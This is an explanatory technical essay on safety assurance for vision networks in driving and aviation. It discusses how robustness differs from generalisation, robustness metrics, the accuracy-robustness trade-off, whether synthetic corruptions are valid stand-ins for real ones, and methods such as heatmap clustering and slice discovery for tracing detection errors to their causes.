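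The draft distinguishes several kinds of expected behaviour. Stability means that the output stays the same under a disturbance, as in the definition of the safe radius. Sensitivity means that it may change within limits, which suits a detector whose reported box should move when the sign moves in the image. The draft then describes several ways to measure robustness:

| Method | What testers measure | How they use the result |
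|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | the difference between scores on normal and on disturbed data | compare it with the largest acceptable drop |
| Targeted tests | the share of disturbed inputs on which the network fails | compare it with the largest acceptable share |
| Reliability engineering | the probability that a random disturbance causes a violation | compare it with the largest acceptable probability |
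| Separability and curvature | estimates based on the geometry of the data and outputs | compare networks with each other only |

Developers have to set and justify the thresholds before the test, and the draft contains no figures. They must test the network against disturbances individually and in meaningful combinations. They should also check the network again after adapting it to the hardware it will run on.

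The third method needs special techniques when violations are rare. If one random disturbance in 100 million is harmful, plain sampling would need several hundred million trials to estimate the rate. Multi-level splitting, one technique in the draft, estimates the rate in stages. Testers first estimate how often the network's safety margin falls below a mild level, then how often, among those cases, it falls below a stricter level, and so on. If each of eight stages has a probability of one in ten, the overall probability is one in 100 million, and each stage needs only a moderate number of trials. Even if the probability is tiny, an attacker might still find a harmful disturbance by searching for one.

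The draft is weaker on attacks. Its very short clause on measuring adversarial robustness lists both PGD and the single-step fast gradient sign method as suitable techniques and does not require a check for gradient masking, so a developer could follow it and still report an inflated robustness figure. The draft also defines robustness broadly enough to include performance on data from outside the intended domain, such as Austrian speech for a system built for the German of Germany. Engineers who use the narrower definition would call this a test of generalisation.

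## Are these two causes or one?

Safety engineers disagree about where to draw the line between the two causes, especially for weather. Sämann and colleagues assign weather and lighting to generalisation and only drops or dirt on the sensor to robustness, while Burton assigns poor weather and lighting to robustness too. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security also treats sign recognition in bad weather as a robustness issue, along with damaged or dirty cameras and signs.

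### Where does the weather belong?

The boundary that Sämann and colleagues draw has some logic. Weather changes the scene, and with it the distribution of the inputs, whereas a drop on the lens degrades the image of a scene that may be familiar. But a single shower wets both the road and the lens, so an error in the rain could fall under either heading. Fog is even harder to classify. It hangs between the object and the camera, so a tester can model it as a disturbance of a clear image, but it also makes drivers switch on their headlights, which changes the scene.

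Other authors separate generalisation from robustness differently, or hardly at all. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) treats fog and heavy rain as conditions that the robustness argument for a driverless regional train must cover. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) separates weather and lighting from noise and distortion, much as Sämann and colleagues do, but places both groups under robustness. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) relates robustness to any variability of the inputs compared with the training data, which leaves little for a separate concept of generalisation to cover.

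The choice of heading affects what a team tests:

| | Fog under generalisation | Fog under robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | real foggy scenes that are new to the network | clear images with fog added in increasing density |
| Result | the share of pedestrians found in fog, weighted by how often fog occurs | the densest fog in which the network still finds each pedestrian |
| Usual remedy | more foggy scenes in the training set | training on artificially disturbed images |
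| What the test can miss | the density at which detection breaks down | other changes that come with real fog, such as glowing headlights |

A network may score well on real foggy scenes only because most of them showed thin mist, and a good score on artificial fog may not hold on a road full of headlights. A team that uses Sämann and colleagues' definitions to plan its data collection and Burton's to plan its robustness tests will test fog twice, which is expensive but harmless. If it uses Burton's definitions for data collection and Sämann and colleagues' for robustness tests, neither plan will include fog.

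Schnitzer and colleagues reduce this risk by breaking each concern down into specific conditions until a metric can provide meaningful evidence. They consider it generally impractical to measure a system's overall robustness, but feasible to measure its resistance to one well-defined condition. A requirement covering "fog with a visibility of 100 metres" means the same whether it is listed under generalisation or robustness.

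BSI's case study on traffic signs contains evidence for both views. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) trained two networks on German signs and counted an image as robust only if the network labelled it correctly under every tested change of a given kind. Both networks did well with rotations and uniform changes in brightness, with at least 93.9% of images robust. But their training had already included random rotations of up to 15 degrees and changes in brightness. When the researchers brightened some parts of a sign and darkened others, as sun and shade do, the networks became much more brittle. Berghoff and colleagues conclude that brittleness partly tracks how well the training data represent a condition, and they suggest better training data, which is also the standard remedy for insufficient generalisation.

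Their results for tiny changes to individual pixels fit this pattern less well. The network that was more accurate on ordinary images (99.0%, against 97.4%) withstood such changes on virtually no images, while the less accurate one withstood them on about half. Part of the difference may come from image size, since the more accurate network's images have about 87 times as many pixels, which gives an attacker more values to change.

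### Splitting one error rate

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* proposes to bring both causes under a single error rate. Its example is a network that detects no-entry signs at an airport so that the aircraft can warn its crew. From the safety objective, the paper derives a limit of 12.4% on the share of images in which the network may miss a sign. It then suggests letting this limit cover failures of both kinds:

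$$R(f) = R^{(r)}(f) + R^{(g)}(f)$$

Here $R(f)$ is the generalisation error, $R^{(r)}(f)$ is the part due to a lack of robustness, and $R^{(g)}(f)$ is the remainder.

The proposal is based mainly on an analogy with conventional aviation software, where engineers treat a lack of robustness as a defect in the requirements. If a program crashes on a strange input, the requirements should have specified how to handle it. Likewise, if a network fails on a hazy image, the engineers have described the operational design domain and its input distribution inadequately. Once they include abnormal and extreme inputs in the distribution, $R(f)$ already counts the failures on them. According to the paper, a practical advantage is that engineers could reuse the empirical risk and related metrics for robustness.

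The paper doesn't apply the formula, though. It derives its requirements without considering robustness, and it assumes that the image processing before the network introduces no adversarial changes. It leaves how to express $R^{(r)}(f)$ to future work, but suggests that it might be the relative frequency of abnormal inputs that lead to failures. It also leaves open how $R^{(r)}(f)$ relates to existing robustness metrics, which may be the harder problem. A safe radius, for example, doesn't reflect how often harmful changes happen. A patch that fools the network every time adds almost nothing to $R(f)$ if an attacker uses it once a year.

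Even for natural disturbances, the two parts are not as easy to separate as the formula suggests. Suppose engineers run a detector on 10,000 inputs that follow the operational profile, and it fails on 190 of them. They clean the lens, photograph the failed scenes again under otherwise identical conditions, and find that 60 of the failures disappear:

$$1.9\% = 0.6\% + 1.3\%$$

Now suppose the engineers also retrain the detector with more data, and 20 of those 60 failures disappear even with the dirt still on the lens. If they first count every failure that a clean lens would fix, the robustness part is 0.6%. If they first count every failure that more data would fix, the robustness part falls to 0.4% and the generalisation part rises to 1.5%. The formula does not determine which order to use. Changing the order shifts the robustness part by 0.2 percentage points, which is more than the 0.6%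 figure's standard error of about 0.08 points.

The engineers could divide the 20 failures equally and report 0.5% and 1.4%, but the equal split would be arbitrary. Reporting these 20 separately would be more useful, because they are the failures for which the engineers can choose between a lens wiper and more data. The other 130 don't all come from insufficient generalisation. Some of the images may be mislabelled, and in others the dirt may have nothing to do with the error.

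The engineers also need to test the inputs that the detector got right. Suppose it gets 15 of these wrong once the lens is clean, perhaps because a smear happened to hide a misleading reflection. The detector then fails on 145 clean inputs, and anyone who compared only the totals would attribute 45 failures to dirt instead of 60. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) studies what researchers can learn from joint counts of right and wrong answers that they can't learn from separate scores.

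### Does robustness cost accuracy?

A network trained to be robust usually does worse on ordinary new images than one trained in the standard way, which suggests that robustness and generalisation are separate properties. Researchers dispute whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task in which robustness conflicts with accuracy. The right answer $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One input value, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%. Each of the $d$ other values is a random number with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of one of these values matches $y$ only 51% of the time, but the sign of their average matches it 99.9% of the time.

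An attacker who may change each value by $2\eta = 0.06$ can make all the weak values look exactly like those of the opposite class. A classifier that uses their average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The value $x_1$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 hardly affects it, and a classifier that uses only $x_1$ stays 95% accurate with or without the attack.

No classifier can combine the two advantages. Under attack, $x_1$ usually points to the right answer and the weak values to the wrong one, so a robust classifier has to side with $x_1$. Without an attack, the two disagree mostly when $x_1$ is wrong, and siding with it produces an error. Since $x_1$ is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, 19 points of accuracy under attack cost at least one point of ordinary accuracy. In general, a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

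$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. More data would not raise these limits, because they follow from the distribution. In experiments with real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly for handwritten digits, but reduced it when they were plentiful.

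Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real images don't behave like this artificial task. They measured the distance between each image and the nearest image of another class. In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair in the training set differed by 0.212 in at least one colour value, nearly seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. If every two classes are at least $2r$ apart, a perfect classifier exists. It assigns an image $x$ to the class with the nearest member:

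$$g(x) = \arg\min_i\; \text{dist}\left(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ is the set of all possible images of class $i$. An attacker who moves a picture of a cat by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from the cats and more than $r$ from everything else. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, by contrast, the classes overlap.

The proof shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists but not how to train one, because nobody has the set of all possible cat photographs. The measured distances are also weaker evidence than they seem, because almost any two unrelated photographs differ by 0.2 in at least one of their 3,072 colour values. Apart from near-duplicates, the classes would probably still be separate with random labels, even though nobody could learn to predict random labels for new photographs.

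The same study's experiments are more informative about the two causes. Yang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked both training images and new ones. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, penalises changes in the output near each image. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, switches off random parts of the network during training.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy, training images | Ordinary accuracy, new images | Accuracy under attack, training images | Accuracy under attack, new images |
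|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |
| TRADES with dropout | 96.6% | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% |

Adversarial training made the network robust on 93.5% of the images it had trained on, but on only 43.5% of new ones. Most of the remaining weakness is therefore a failure to generalise robustness to new images. Dropout, a remedy for poor generalisation, improved robustness on new images when combined with TRADES. Combined with plain adversarial training, it raised ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 but slightly lowered accuracy under attack, so it doesn't reliably improve robustness.

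In practice, adversarially trained networks have remained less accurate on undisturbed images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the adversarially trained networks were 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. Only two were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by 0.4 points or less. About half of the comparisons are approximate because Bunzel had to use the published accuracy of a related design. With exact matches only, the average difference ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

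The same data also support Yang and colleagues in one respect. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust networks averaged 93.7% on undisturbed images, while all 98 robust networks compared averaged 87.5%. Developers have found ways to improve accuracy and robustness together, probably with larger networks and more data, so the accuracy lost for each point of robustness is not fixed. But *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

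*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) blames shortcuts (spurious cues). A network that stops using them loses accuracy on data from its training source but gains accuracy on data from elsewhere, as a skin-lesion classifier would if it stopped relying on surgical ink. The paper proposes using only features that cause the right answer. This argument concerns robustness to a change of environment, which is generalisation in the narrower vocabulary. It doesn't show that the same features would withstand an attack on individual pixels.

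### Do artificial disturbances predict natural ones?

If robustness to artificial disturbances predicted performance on images from new places, developers could save a lot of money and would have less reason to distinguish between the two causes.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. They call a shift synthetic if somebody has modified existing images and natural if the images are unmodified but come from a different source. To allow for differences in general accuracy, they first estimated how accurate an ordinary network would be on the shifted images, given its accuracy on the standard ones. The difference from this expectation is the effective robustness:

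$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\left(\text{acc}_1(f)\right)$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy on the standard test set, $\text{acc}_2$ is the accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ is a curve fitted to networks without special robustness training. Suppose one network falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but if the curve predicts 70% for the first and 80% for the second, the first has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second has −4.

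Robustness to synthetic shifts was a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. Among networks with special training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness on artificial corruptions and on ImageNetV2, the replicated test set, was 0.24. For adversarial attacks it was −0.05. A benefit would be rather hard to detect on ImageNetV2, because its images differ only slightly from the originals, but Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions with their other natural shifts.

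Adversarially trained networks were an exception on two sets of video frames, where their effective robustness averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points. The test on these sets takes the worst prediction among nearly identical neighbouring frames, which makes it the natural shift most like a small perturbation. In a direct comparison, however, adversarial training lowered absolute accuracy on these frames by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points. Larger and more diverse training sets also helped with several natural shifts, though not reliably. The best network trained on such a set reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while another, trained on 300 times the usual amount of data, showed no improvement.

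Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion for road scenes. They took networks trained to label every pixel in ordinary street scenes and compared their scores on artificially corrupted images with their scores on real photographs taken in bad weather and at night.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
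|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that developers don't need to photograph bad weather. Skipping the photographs would be a bad decision for fog, because a correlation of 0.349 means that scores in artificial fog account for only about 12% of the variation in scores in real fog. Artificial frost, a semi-transparent picture of ice laid over the scene, was a better predictor.

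The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, so part of their 0.759 correlation may arise because networks that perform better overall do so in all conditions. Taori and colleagues removed the effect of overall performance before calculating their correlations. A developer can use the raw correlation to choose among existing networks. But it doesn't show that training a network to withstand artificial snow will help it in real snow, and even a perfect correlation wouldn't let the developer predict how many pedestrians the network will miss there.

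Later work adds to doubts about single robustness scores. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that the ranking of networks can change with the strength of a disturbance, so a developer who averages over all strengths may choose the wrong network for heavy fog. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 visual corruptions on which accuracy and robustness correlated only weakly for networks that process images and text. *CNS-Bench* also found that a standard classifier improved on real shifted images after retraining on equal parts of synthetic and ordinary images, without losing much accuracy on the original ones.

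### Keep the distinction or drop it?

There is a good case for dropping the distinction for natural disturbances. Dirt, fog and low sun are all conditions in which a car has to work, and the harm to somebody hit by the car is the same whichever category engineers put them in. More representative training data can reduce errors of both kinds. The names also overlap already, since Agnihotri and colleagues call a network's lowest score under any of the 15 artificial corruptions the "Generalization Ability Measure". A single error rate can also be compared directly with a safety objective, unlike a mean corruption error or a safe radius.

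But treating the two causes as one doesn't make their tests interchangeable. Taori and colleagues' results mean that a developer cannot present a good score on artificial corruptions as evidence that a network will work in a new city. Nor does high accuracy show that a network is robust, since BSI's more accurate sign classifier was also easier to attack. Testing the fog requirement requires real foggy scenes to estimate how often the network fails, and artificial fog of increasing density to find the density at which it starts to fail.

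Deliberate attacks are the best reason to keep robustness as a separate requirement. According to Yang and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the error rate on undisturbed new images from 6.2% to 16.5%, and lowered it under attack from 100% to 56.5%. If a fraction $q$ of all inputs is under attack, adversarial training reduces the overall error rate only if

$$43.5\,q > 10.3\,(1-q)$$

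which requires $q$ to exceed 19%. No road has attacks on one image in five, so a manufacturer that looked only at the overall error rate would always choose the network that fails under every attack. The rate would also give no warning if an effective patch became public and people started sticking it on signs. For natural disturbances, engineers can reasonably use one error rate and treat the split between the causes as a guide to remedies, but they need to set the limit for attacks separately, according to what an attacker could do.

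## How do analysts trace an error to its cause?

An inductive safety analysis starts from a network's possible weaknesses and works forward to the harm they could do. Engineers base it on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they list the ways a component can fail, with the causes, consequences and countermeasures for each. A deductive analysis starts from an error that has occurred and works back to its cause. Burton considers it necessary to combine the two. Any list of possible weaknesses will have gaps, and testing reveals only the weaknesses that the tests happen to trigger.

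His sample analysis of a pedestrian detector is inductive and includes these three rows:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Countermeasure and metric before deployment | Countermeasure and metric in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | insufficient generalisation | underspecification; people cannot oversee enough of what the network learns | balanced training set; coverage of the operational design domain | none |
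| Missed pedestrian | insufficient robustness | the network is sensitive to minor changes in the input | adversarial training; robustness to attacks and other perturbations | robustness certificates; strength of perturbation they cover |
| False alarm | insufficient generalisation | distribution shift | none | detection of out-of-distribution inputs; diagnostic coverage |

Burton gives no countermeasure before deployment for the last row, presumably because the shift happens afterwards. Another row of his table attributes missed pedestrians to insufficient generalisation, and lists a balanced training set as the remedy and a comparison with other sensors as the check in operation. Two rows therefore fit a missed pedestrian, and an engineer can't tell from the table which one applies. There is little official guidance on this. *Identifying machine learning deviations*, part of the guidance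 from the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, lists identifying why a network might deviate from its required behaviour as an objective, but the entry under practical guidance is "To be determined".

### Diagnosing one missed pedestrian

Suppose that a test car is driving through a town on a foggy morning. A pedestrian in a pale rain poncho crosses the road, and the network misses the pedestrian in 30 consecutive frames, about one second of video. The fog may be to blame, which would make this a robustness error if engineers count fog as a disturbance. Or the training data may contain too few ponchos, which would make it a generalisation error. (All figures in this example are invented.)

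The engineers first check the label and the sensor by looking at the raw recording, to confirm that the object really is a person and that the camera delivered complete, properly exposed frames. Then they run the recorded frames through the network on a laboratory computer. The network misses the pedestrian again, with a confidence of about 0.3, below the 0.5 required to report one. If it had found the pedestrian, the fault would have been in the car's software or in the conversion of the network for the car's hardware. The engineers also check how annotators labelled similar people in the training data. If the annotators had marked people in ponchos as "other object", adding more images with the same labels would only reinforce the error.

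Next they remove the suspected disturbance by filming the same person on a clear morning, in the same poncho and on the same route. The network finds the pedestrian in 27 of 30 frames. They then add artificial fog to a clear recording of somebody in a dark coat, and the network still finds that person in 28 of 30 frames. So fog seems to have been necessary for most of the misses, but not enough to cause them by itself. Removing the fog from the original frames by computer would be easier, but the software also changes contrast and texture, which makes the result hard to interpret.

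This experiment needs a control, because a network close to its threshold may change its answer after almost any alteration. The engineers therefore shift the original foggy frames by a few pixels and compress them again. The network still misses the pedestrian in 29 of 30 frames, so the clear weather probably made the difference.

To find out whether the pedestrian was unfamiliar, the engineers measure the distance to the training data. They use a network that turns each image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, such that similar images get similar numbers, and look for the nearest training image $x_i$:

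$$d(x) = \min_i \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert$$

To interpret the distance, the engineers also calculate it for pedestrians in the held-out test set. The pedestrian in the poncho is farther from the training data than 98% of them. The engineers use the clear-weather picture, since fog would add to the distance. They also avoid taking $\phi$ from the detector, because the distance would then leave out details that the detector ignores. They search the training set and find ponchos on only 40 of its 60,000 pedestrians. But the detector finds most of the other pedestrians in the farthest 2%, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the error.

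The clear-weather drive also differed from the foggy one in its light and its parked cars. In a simulator, the engineers can keep all of that fixed and change one property of the scene at a time. They simulate the crossing 1,000 times for each combination of clothing and weather and record the share of frames in which the network misses the pedestrian:

| Clothing | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
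| Dark coat | 2% | 5% |
| Pale coat | 3% | 38% |
| Dark poncho | 7% | 12% |
| Pale poncho | 9% | 46% |

The poncho adds 5 to 8 percentage points whatever the colour and weather. Fog adds 3 to 5 points for dark clothing but 35 to 37 for pale clothing. The main cause was therefore the low contrast between pale clothing and fog, which neither of the original explanations mentioned. If the engineers had started from a dark coat in clear air and changed only one property at a time, they would have found that pale cloth adds 1 point, a poncho 5 and fog 3. Adding these to the starting error rate would have predicted 11% for the pale poncho in fog, but the actual rate was 46%. Because of such interactions, a detector's overall error rate also can't be divided exactly between the two causes.

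In the last experiment, the engineers retrain the network with targeted data to see whether the error disappears. They prepare three sets of 2,000 extra images: random street scenes, ponchos in clear weather, and pale clothing in fog. They train five networks on each set to allow for differences between random seeds, and test the networks on new recordings of people in pale ponchos in fog. The miss rate falls from 46% to 43% with the random images, to 38% with the ponchos, and to 14% with pale clothing in fog.

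This agrees with the simulation, but a successful remedy doesn't prove the cause. The foggy images may have taught the network to report any faint upright shape, and it would then also report posts and bins. The engineers have to check the false alarms and the results on ordinary scenes before they conclude that the network has learned to detect pale clothing in fog.

### Reruns in research and practice

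Researchers have begun to automate such experiments for whole driving systems. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removed one object at a time from scenes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and measured how the simulated car's driving changed. It then judged attention, the weights with which the car's planning network combines information about different objects, against these measured effects. The paper disputes that a high weight shows that an object influenced the driving.

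*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a search for the conditions without which a failure would not have happened. The search uses a third of the 100 to 400 simulation runs available and looks for the smallest change to the original scenario that avoids the failure. The change must be small because removing fog, darkness, traffic and pedestrians all at once would also avoid the failure, but would not show which of them it depended on.

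All these methods need a scene that engineers can replay. After an accident on a public road, they may have only the recording. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) contrasts ROCAS, a tool that reruns a scenario many times with altered software settings and physical conditions, with a procedure for heavy vehicles that works from the recording alone. This procedure is much easier to apply, but it only ranks possible causes, which engineers still have to test. It also has to consider causes outside the network, since a study the paper cites sorted 499 bugs in two driving systems into 13 root causes, in components from perception to control.

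### Grouping errors with heatmaps

Analysts cannot run five experiments on each of several thousand errors, so they group errors that look alike and investigate a few from each group. They can group errors using heatmaps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to the network's output. If the heatmaps of many errors highlight the same object, that object may be involved in the cause. But *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) points out that inspecting every heatmap by eye is not feasible for a large test set.

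Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, let a program do the comparison. Their method, HUDD, makes heatmaps of the network's internal layers as well as of the image. It starts with the score of the chosen answer and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. In a simple layer, neuron $i$ receives the relevance

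$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i\, w_{ik}^{+}}{\sum_j a_j\, w_{jk}^{+}}\; R_k$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $w_{ik}^{+}$ is its weight on neuron $k$ in the next layer (counting only positive weights), and $R_k$ is the relevance of that next neuron. Each neuron thus gets credit in proportion to what it contributed.

HUDD then calculates the distance between the heatmaps of every pair of misclassified images. It starts with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the most similar clusters, stopping at the point where having more clusters would bring little benefit. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. Engineers then look at a few images from each cluster and try to work out what they have in common.

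Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks, four of them for monitoring drivers. If engineers inspected five images per cluster, they would have to look at between 1.5% and 23% of the errors. The researchers then used the clusters to choose additional training images from a large pool. As a control, they retrained the same networks with the same number of labelled images drawn at random from the pool.

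| Network's task | Errors | Clusters | Accuracy before | After targeted retraining | After the better untargeted retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head position | 1,580 | 17 | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |
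| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |

Targeted retraining improved the facial-landmark network by 30.24 points, but retraining with random images improved it by 28.84. Across the six networks, targeted retraining gained only 0.30 to 2.08 points more than retraining with random images. Without this comparison, the 30-point gain would have looked like strong evidence that the clusters had identified the causes of the errors. One likely reason the gains from random images were so large is that the original training images for head position and facial landmarks showed only six artificial faces, and the pool added two new ones, so almost any new image helped.

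The clusters themselves are more convincing. A simulator had produced many of the images, so Fahmy and colleagues knew the exact gaze angle, head position and lighting in each of those. Before examining the clusters, they listed values they expected to cause errors, such as a gaze angle on the border between two classes. They counted a cluster as explained if one of these properties varied at most half as much within the cluster as among all errors and its average was close to a listed value. This was true of 87% of clusters for gaze direction, 88% for head position and 57% for closed eyes.

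One cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no output class. More training images could not have fixed this, so the developers had to add a class. Other clusters showed barely visible pupils or gaze angles near a border. But the method doesn't compare the clusters with images that the network classified correctly. If many of those also had barely visible pupils, this property would explain less about the errors than it seems to. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) introduces SAFE, a successor that needs no access to the network's internal values. SAFE finds similar kinds of clusters, but engineers still have to determine the cause.

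### Slice discovery

Slice discovery methods search a test set for groups of similar images on which the network does badly, even if nobody has labelled what the images have in common. For example, networks that detect collapsed lungs have relied on chest drains, which doctors insert as a treatment. Such networks often miss patients who don't have a drain yet. Hospital records may not list who has one, so these patients may not be labelled as a group.

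*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a network that assigns similar numbers to an image and a sentence that describes it. It groups images by these numbers, the correct answer and the output of the network being tested, so that each group contains similar images with similar errors. To find a possible description of a group, it looks for a phrase whose numbers are close to the group's.

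Domino's developers tested it in 1,235 settings with photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each setting they built in a weakness on a known slice, or subset, of the data, so they could check Domino's answers. Some slices were rare in the training data, some broke a correlation the network relied on, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named the slice exactly in 35% of the settings. All three kinds of weakness come from the training data, so the results may not extend to errors caused by insufficient robustness.

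Analysts also have to interpret the groups correctly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 groups of images from Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot, with random selections of errors for comparison. The participants wrote 180 hypotheses about where an object detector fails. To check a hypothesis such as "stop signs in snow", the researchers collected up to 40 matching images and measured the detector's accuracy on them.

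Participants were right more often with groups from the two methods than with randomly chosen errors. But hypotheses that fitted more of the images in a group were not significantly more likely to be correct, and different people often drew different conclusions from the same group. This could seriously mislead a carmaker trying to explain why its detector misses stop signs. Even if ten of the twelve missed signs in a group are snowy, snow may not be the cause, because the detector may do well on most other snowy signs.

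With newer methods, analysts try to make the hypothesis explicit before testing it. *FailureAtlas* (2025) reports that many researchers have moved from grouping images first to tagging each image and then looking for tags associated with errors. According to *CASPER* (2026), LADDER retrieves sentences about properties that contribute to errors and collects the images that lack these properties.

Simple tags can't express a relationship such as "bicycle partly hidden by a person". *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to propose hypotheses as whole sentences. A second model, which processes images and text, rates from 0 to 1 how well each object matches a sentence. The program keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more frequent as the match improves. It kept "dumpsters that look like trucks" but rejected "very distant cars", for which the errors showed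 no consistent trend.

To evaluate the method, three experienced researchers defined 21 weaknesses of object detectors, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these weaknesses and to a similar list for image segmentation. Of the ten objects that the program ranked highest for each weakness, 73% belonged to it, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. The trend test uses the steepest rise in any small section of the data, which could favour chance patterns, but a stricter test based on rank correlation gave nearly the same overall score (0.78, against 0.77).

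Zhang and colleagues also used one of the weaknesses to guide retraining. Ordinary further training on bicycle images raised a detector's average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6, while giving extra weight to bicycles partly hidden by people raised it to 33.6. This result favours targeted retraining more than HUDD's does. But the network trained with the extra weighting also used a different training procedure, and the score covers all bicycles, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the diagnosis.

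### When fog only accompanies the errors

Suppose that a detector misses 6.6% of pedestrians in fog and 1.7% in clear air. A slice discovery program would rightly report foggy images as a weak slice, and the developers might start collecting more of them. But fog is most common early in the morning, and the test images can be divided by time of day:

| | Fog | Clear air |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn | 64 of 800 missed (8%) | 72 of 900 missed (8%) |
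| Daylight | 2 of 200 missed (1%) | 81 of 8,100 missed (1%) |
| All | 66 of 1,000 missed (6.6%) | 153 of 9,000 missed (1.7%) |

At any given time of day, fog makes no difference to the detector. It has trouble with the dim light at dawn, so more foggy images taken at noon would not help it. Analysts can see this in the table only because somebody recorded the time of day.

With many recorded properties, hardly any two images agree on all but one, so analysts have to compare images that are merely similar. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, did this with 24,424 pedestrians in simulated street scenes. The simulator draws each pedestrian from a stock of digital figures, and the network outlined some figures much worse than others. For each pedestrian $x$ of one figure, the researchers looked for the most similar pedestrian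 $y$ of another, judging by distance from the car, visibility, size and position in the image. They discarded pairs that were too different and averaged the remaining differences in performance:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{(x,y) \in C} \left[P(x) - P(y)\right]$$

Here $C$ is the set of pairs and $P$ is the overlap between the network's outline and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

| Figures compared | Difference between plain averages | Difference between matched pedestrians |
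|---|---|---|
| 4 and 9 | 0.163 | 0.009 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.156 | 0.051 |
| 4 and 23 | 0.183 | 0.222 |

Figure 9 did badly mainly because it tended to appear in difficult positions, so Gannamaneni and colleagues advise against simply generating more images of it. Figure 23 did badly even in comparable positions and was rarer in the training data than the best-performing figure, so more images of Figure 23 could help.

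Matching by size would hide a real weakness if figure 9 were a child, because small size is part of being a child. The analysis also leaves out pedestrians whom the network missed entirely, although these matter most for safety. Like the table for fog, it can't account for properties that nobody recorded.

Another approach is to change values inside the network. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) works with networks that first estimate properties people can understand, such as a bird's size, and then derive the answer from these estimates. An analyst can overwrite one estimate and see whether the answer changes. The paper applies this to a well-known set of bird pictures in which most land birds appear in front of land and most water birds in front of water. Researchers usually blame the background when a network mistakes a land bird on water for a water bird.

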